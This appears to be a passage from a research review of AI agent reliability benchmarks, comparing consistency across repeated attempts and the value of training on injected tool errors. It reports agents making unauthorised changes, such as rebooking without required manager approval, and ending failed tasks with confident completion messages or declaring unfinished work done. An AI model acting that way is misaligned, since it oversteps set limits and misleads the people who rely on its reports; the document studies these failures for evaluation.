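Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Opus completes almost twice as many tasks on every attempt and also fails more than twice as many on every attempt. Opus is the better choice if the operator can find out which tasks it handles and send the rest to people. GPT-5.4 is more useful if somebody checks each result and can ask for another attempt.

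Real agents depart far from the simple formula. If GPT-5.4 had a 65% chance of success on every task, its chance of completing a given task 20 times in a row would be 0.02%, and it probably wouldn't do so for any of the 507 tasks. It did so for 128, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are weak evidence of reliability for a payment tool, because a task with a true success rate of 86% would produce such a run about one time in 20. The published percentages for success in all 20 attempts also need care. Li, Ko and colleagues report 17.6% for Kimi-K3 and 10.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, but Microsoft's counts of 68 and 38 tasks come to 13.4% and 7.5%.

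*Key Findings*, from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports a similar gap between what agents can do and what they do consistently. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on structured tasks and almost none on open-ended ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

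Training on injected errors could therefore raise an agent's average accuracy without changing its consistency. Most studies in the earlier sections report averages, so their results can't rule this out.

### Consistency without injected errors

Reinforcement learning can improve consistency, as the last two rows of the table show. The number of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B completed on every attempt rose from 38 to 107, but the number it completed at least once fell by seven. Microsoft describes the model as more repeatable but not broader.

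The training used 187 tasks from outside the benchmark, with different tools, policies and types of business. Microsoft had the model try each candidate task several times before training and kept those with an estimated success rate between 8% and 90%, because GRPO gets no training signal from groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail. The reward was 1 if the final check passed and 0 otherwise.

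Microsoft does not mention injecting errors in its description of the training. The model did encounter error messages, because the tools in ThinkingBox report failed calls to the agent, but which errors it saw depended largely on its own actions.

In one benchmark task, a traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. The original model changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunding money and marking the ticket as solved. After training, it never changed the booking in 20 attempts, and every record was correct in 19 of them. The original model's calls were valid and the tools accepted them, so only a check against the policy could reveal the mistake.

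A study of error injection should therefore include a model trained this way as a comparison. That would be fairly easy because Microsoft has released the benchmark and the training software.

The results come from a simulation and from one published checkpoint of this model. The training and test tasks share a framework and a style, and Microsoft hasn't measured whether the gains carry over to unrelated agents. The simulated users are cooperative, never change their goals and never misremember a detail. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the check doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that made the right change and then described it wrongly would pass.

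### Failures that look like successes

Microsoft also examined how many failures an operator could have spotted without checking the database. Twelve models produced 79,853 failed attempts. In 67% of them, the agent had called at least one tool that changes records, had received no explicit error in its last tool response, and had ended with a message that signalled completion. The database told a different story:

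| What was wrong in the database | Share of failed attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| A field had the wrong value | 78 |
| The agent had made a change that nobody requested | 43 |
| A required change was missing | 25 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one attempt can contain several errors.

However, explicit errors were common earlier in the failed attempts. Li, Ko and colleagues gave each failure one main label. On average across 14 models, 80% of failures were labelled "tool usage", meaning the agent ran into a tool error, an unmet precondition or an empty search and didn't recover. In some cases the agent carried on as if the call had worked, so a failure that began with a visible problem could end with a confident message to the customer.

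That is the best argument in these results for training agents to recover. But the labels describe what appears in the record, not what caused the failure. An agent might get an error message, fail to resolve it, and then fail the task because it misread the refund policy. To judge how much such errors matter, we would need to know how often successful attempts contain similar ones.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, examined successful and failed attempts at tasks in their benchmark, Toolathlon. Its 108 tasks span 32 real applications, such as email, spreadsheets and online shops, and take about 20 turns on average. Across models, the researchers found no significant link between how often calls failed and how many tasks a model completed. They suggest an error message can help an agent work out how a tool behaves.

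Within most models, though, attempts with tool errors succeeded less often than attempts without any. The gap was largest for GPT-5. Task difficulty probably explains part of it, since a hard task is less likely to be completed and also takes more calls, each of which could produce an error. Because each model attempted every task three times, the researchers could have reduced the influence of difficulty by comparing a model's attempts at the same task.

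In some of Toolathlon's failures, the agent made no wrong call but stopped before the task was done, and a corrected call can't teach it to continue. Claude 4 Sonnet had to update a list of software tasks from the work of more than ten developers, but its final list had 91 rows instead of 116. Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse hit songs from every year of the 1940s. It finished 1940, explained that the same steps would work for the other years, and declared the task complete.

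Failures may also become harder to see as models improve. IT Brew reports on a test in which models made many successive edits to documents. Weaker models mostly damaged the documents by deleting content, while the strongest ones were more likely to corrupt it, and a wrong number is harder to notice than a missing paragraph. Philippe Laban of Microsoft Research told the site that the test deliberately stresses long chains of edits and doesn't measure business outcomes.

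### How training errors differ from real ones

Most errors in the training and test data are explicit. ToolWeave's rules mainly produce calls that break a schema, and all six runtime faults in AgentRobustBench return an error message. But the most common violation in Princeton's evaluation was a wrong charge or refund. A payment system will usually accept a wrong amount without returning an error, so a model can get very good at responding to error messages without making fewer of these mistakes.

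Faults are also far more frequent in tests than any company would tolerate. Bench2Robust disrupts 40% of calls to working tools, and Zhou and colleagues make the first call fail in every runtime test. The rates are set this high so that each model faces the same fault at the same point, but readers have to scale the results down to estimate the effect in deployment.

Perturbed training raised accuracy by about 9 points over clean training when every request contained a fault. If the first call failed in only 1% of requests, the same effect would produce about 9 more correct answers per 10,000 requests. Long tasks would benefit more. If each call has a 1% chance of failing, 18% of tasks with 20 calls contain at least one failure, and a 9-point gain on those tasks would raise overall accuracy by 1.6 points. That could still be worthwhile, but it is much smaller than the 9-point gain on the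 benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues based their perturbations on bug reports, which show that a fault can happen but not how often. A test can therefore include realistic types of fault at unrealistic rates.

Some of those bugs are also beyond the model's control. In one report, a program with no time limit waits forever for a slow tool. In another, two servers register tools with the same name and the agent software freezes. The benchmark represents the slow tool as a timeout message that the model can respond to. In the original bug, the model never gets another turn, so the developer has to fix the software.

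Differences in software can also undo the effects of training. Microsoft warns that the training and evaluation programs must read the model's output identically, including argument names and types. If the training program accepts the text "201.40" as a number but the deployed program rejects it, training has rewarded calls that will fail in use. Running the same recorded outputs through both programs would reveal the difference.

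Nearly all the training studies use models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion, 40 times as many as the largest of them, though it uses only 104 billion at a time. A small model may gain from injected errors because it learns to read an error message and try again, which a stronger model already does. In Princeton's evaluation, most models scored near the maximum for handling technical faults but differed widely in how well they handled reworded instructions. Those models therefore have little to gain from training on simulated timeouts, unless the faults are much more frequent or persistent.

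### What the strongest models still get wrong

On AutomationBench, which the automation company Zapier created, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 score well above their predecessors but still fail most tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Model | AutomationBench (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4 |

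The size of OpenAI's latest improvement is uncertain. Zapier's Wade Foster put GPT-5.6 Sol's score at 28.8% in a post reproduced by eChai Ventures. If that score is right, Astra gained about 13 points rather than 23.

On ThinkingBox, a model can have a higher average score without consistently completing more tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest average, 67.2%, but there are 241 tasks it completes every time, the same number as for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra averages seven points less than GPT-5.4, but it completes 231 tasks every time, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. Arena, a site that ranks models, puts Claude Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at the top for completing agent tasks, but a ranking doesn't show how often they fail.

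So the strongest models still fail a third of ThinkingBox's tasks and more than half of AutomationBench's. Whether injected errors would help them depends on what kind of mistake they make. Li, Ko and colleagues give the share of failures in which a model successfully changed a record but left it in the wrong state. Multiplying by each model's failure rate gives the share of all attempts:

| Model | Wrong update (% of failures) | Wrong update (% of all attempts) |
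|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro | 27.8 | 22.4 |

By this measure, the best models now rarely make outright wrong updates. The true rates may be higher, because each failure gets only one label, so an attempt with both an unresolved tool error and a wrong update may be counted only as a tool error.

In ThinkingBox, unresolved tool errors and searches account for 96% of Opus 5's failures and 97% of Astra's. Princeton found that most models handle faults well, but the two evaluations probably measure different problems. An agent can often get past a technical fault by repeating the call. ThinkingBox's category also includes empty searches and unmet preconditions, such as a missing approval. Repeating the call doesn't help in those cases, and the agent has to work out which record, rule or person it needs.

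Injected errors for these models would therefore have to be quite different from most in the published datasets. A dialogue in which `requester_id` has the wrong type would teach them little. In a more useful dialogue, the agent might search under the wrong name, get an empty result, and check the customer's details before concluding that she has no ticket. In another, a payment tool could confirm the wrong amount, and the agent would compare the confirmation to the invoice before replying. None of the training studies tested such data on a model this strong.

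The companies that build these models could run that test, but they publish little about their training data. OpenAI credits part of Astra's progress to targeted training for professional environments and reports that the model waits for the user's answer before making consequential decisions. OpenAI doesn't say whether that training included injected errors, so we can't tell from Astra's scores whether training on them helps.

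Microsoft estimated the cost of each task that a model always completes by dividing the cost of running the whole benchmark by the number of such tasks. Reinforcement learning cut this figure from $24.36 to $8.00 for Qwen3.8-27B. That is close to, but still above, the $6.80 for GPT-5.4 and $7.80 for Claude Opus 5.5, which a company could use without training a model itself. The estimates exclude the cost of training and of any damage from failed attempts.
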